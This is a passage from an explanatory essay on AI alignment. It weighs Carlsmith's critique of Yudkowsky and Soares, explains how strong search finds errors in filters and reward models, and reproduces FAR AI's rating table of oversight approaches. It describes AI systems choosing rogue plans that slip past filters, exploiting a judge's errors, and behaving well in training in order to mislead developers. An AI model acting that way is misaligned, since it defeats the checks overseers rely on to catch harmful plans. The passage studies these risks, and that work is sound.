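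A system that searches hard for something other than honesty can still find the filter's errors. Suppose a developer tells it to make money, one plan in a thousand is rogue, and every rogue plan is more profitable than every honest one. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of rogue plans lets through about one rogue plan for every million plans considered. If the system considers a million plans and picks the most profitable one that passes, it has a 63 per cent chance of picking a rogue plan, by the same calculation as before.

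Carlsmith concedes this problem in general terms. Researchers call it the nearest unblocked neighbour, since a system that cannot take one harmful route may find a similar one that the rule does not cover. He hopes to reduce it by limiting which rogue options are available at all, which in the example would lower the share of rogue plans. His other concessions are also substantial:

- A constraint with too little weight gives way when the stakes are high, while one with too much weight makes the system too cautious to be useful.
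- Strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation.
- A system might behave well in training in order to mislead its developers, which an image classifier does not do.
- A system that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard of reliability than an image classifier.

He therefore defends the approach mainly for systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find a better one. He thinks relying on strange motives to restrain a system more intelligent than people is extremely dangerous.

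Yudkowsky and Soares address the comparison with today's systems in the book's online supplement. They say that current systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but that a superintelligent one would meet them constantly because it would have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might raise a system's abilities only while it has no options for going rogue, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom.

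His criticism of the book is fair where the book infers disaster from imperfection alone. But his comparison with image classifiers is weakest for capable planners, the case his argument most depends on. Image classifiers are reliable on photographs that nobody has selected to fool them, whereas a capable planner searches through many plans and may find ones that a filter wrongly approves. How well a filter withstands that search is an empirical question, and good behaviour in ordinary use is only indirect evidence.

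### Which methods reward exploiting the judge

Training methods differ in how much they push a system towards a judge's errors. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR AI, whose researchers took part in the attacks on KataGo, compared five approaches that each use a helper model to train or check the main system. Its ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements.

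| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
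| Auditing tools that look for faults | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training against a reward model rewards exploiting its errors, because any error that raises the score counts as success. Imitation rewards only matching the examples, so the closest equivalent is copying them too exactly, which is fairly harmless. This supports Grace's comparison with image generators, but imitation also stops at roughly human ability. A model could go further by consulting copies of itself. It would benefit from avoiding questions that lead its copies to make mistakes, but one bad answer could spread through all the reasoning that depends on it.

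A developer who has spent a lot of money on a system will probably not discard it after one failed audit. If the developer adjusts the training and tries again until the system passes, the repeated attempts amount to a search for a system that the auditing tool wrongly approves. This weakens the tool's apparent safety advantage, which is that it gives the main system no score to raise.

A judge that keeps learning during training can recover from its errors if people notice the exploit and correct the judge in time. The Go experiments suggest that they may not have long. An adversary that started with random play was decisively beating the unrepaired KataGo after 0.3 per cent as much training as KataGo had received, and a version hardened against attack after 6 per cent. If an exploit also fooled people, they would not correct the judge.

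### When divergence matters most

Strong search is the first condition that makes a flawed concept dangerous, and the danger is greater if the judge is never retrained. Suppose that each time the system chooses a bad plan, people notice and retrain the judge, which removes half of its remaining errors. After ten such repairs, the chance of a bad choice among a million plans falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if the system considers ten times as many plans after the first repair, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. To stop the risk from rising, repairs therefore have to reduce errors at least as fast as the search grows, and the new ring attacks on repaired Go programs show that fixing known errors may leave similar ones in place.

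Repair also requires that people survive the error and can undo it. A system that considers only 1,000 plans for each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing badly each time, but a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 decisions. For a chatbot, that means about one bad answer in a thousand, but even one bad decision may be too many if nobody can reverse it. FAR AI's researchers use a similar distinction to define success. They would tolerate attackers who permanently trick a system into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade, or who temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the harm does not last and the attackers eventually run out of ways to trick it. They estimate only a 20 per cent chance of meeting even this lenient standard before AI transforms the world.

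Ordinary comments are rarely written to exploit a toxicity classifier's errors, and a moderator can restore a comment it wrongly removes. Training against a reward model involves a much stronger search for high-scoring outputs, which can include ones that exploit the model's errors, but developers can inspect the trained system and start again before they release it. The danger is greatest when a system uses a fixed learned standard to choose among vast numbers of plans and can act in ways nobody can undo.
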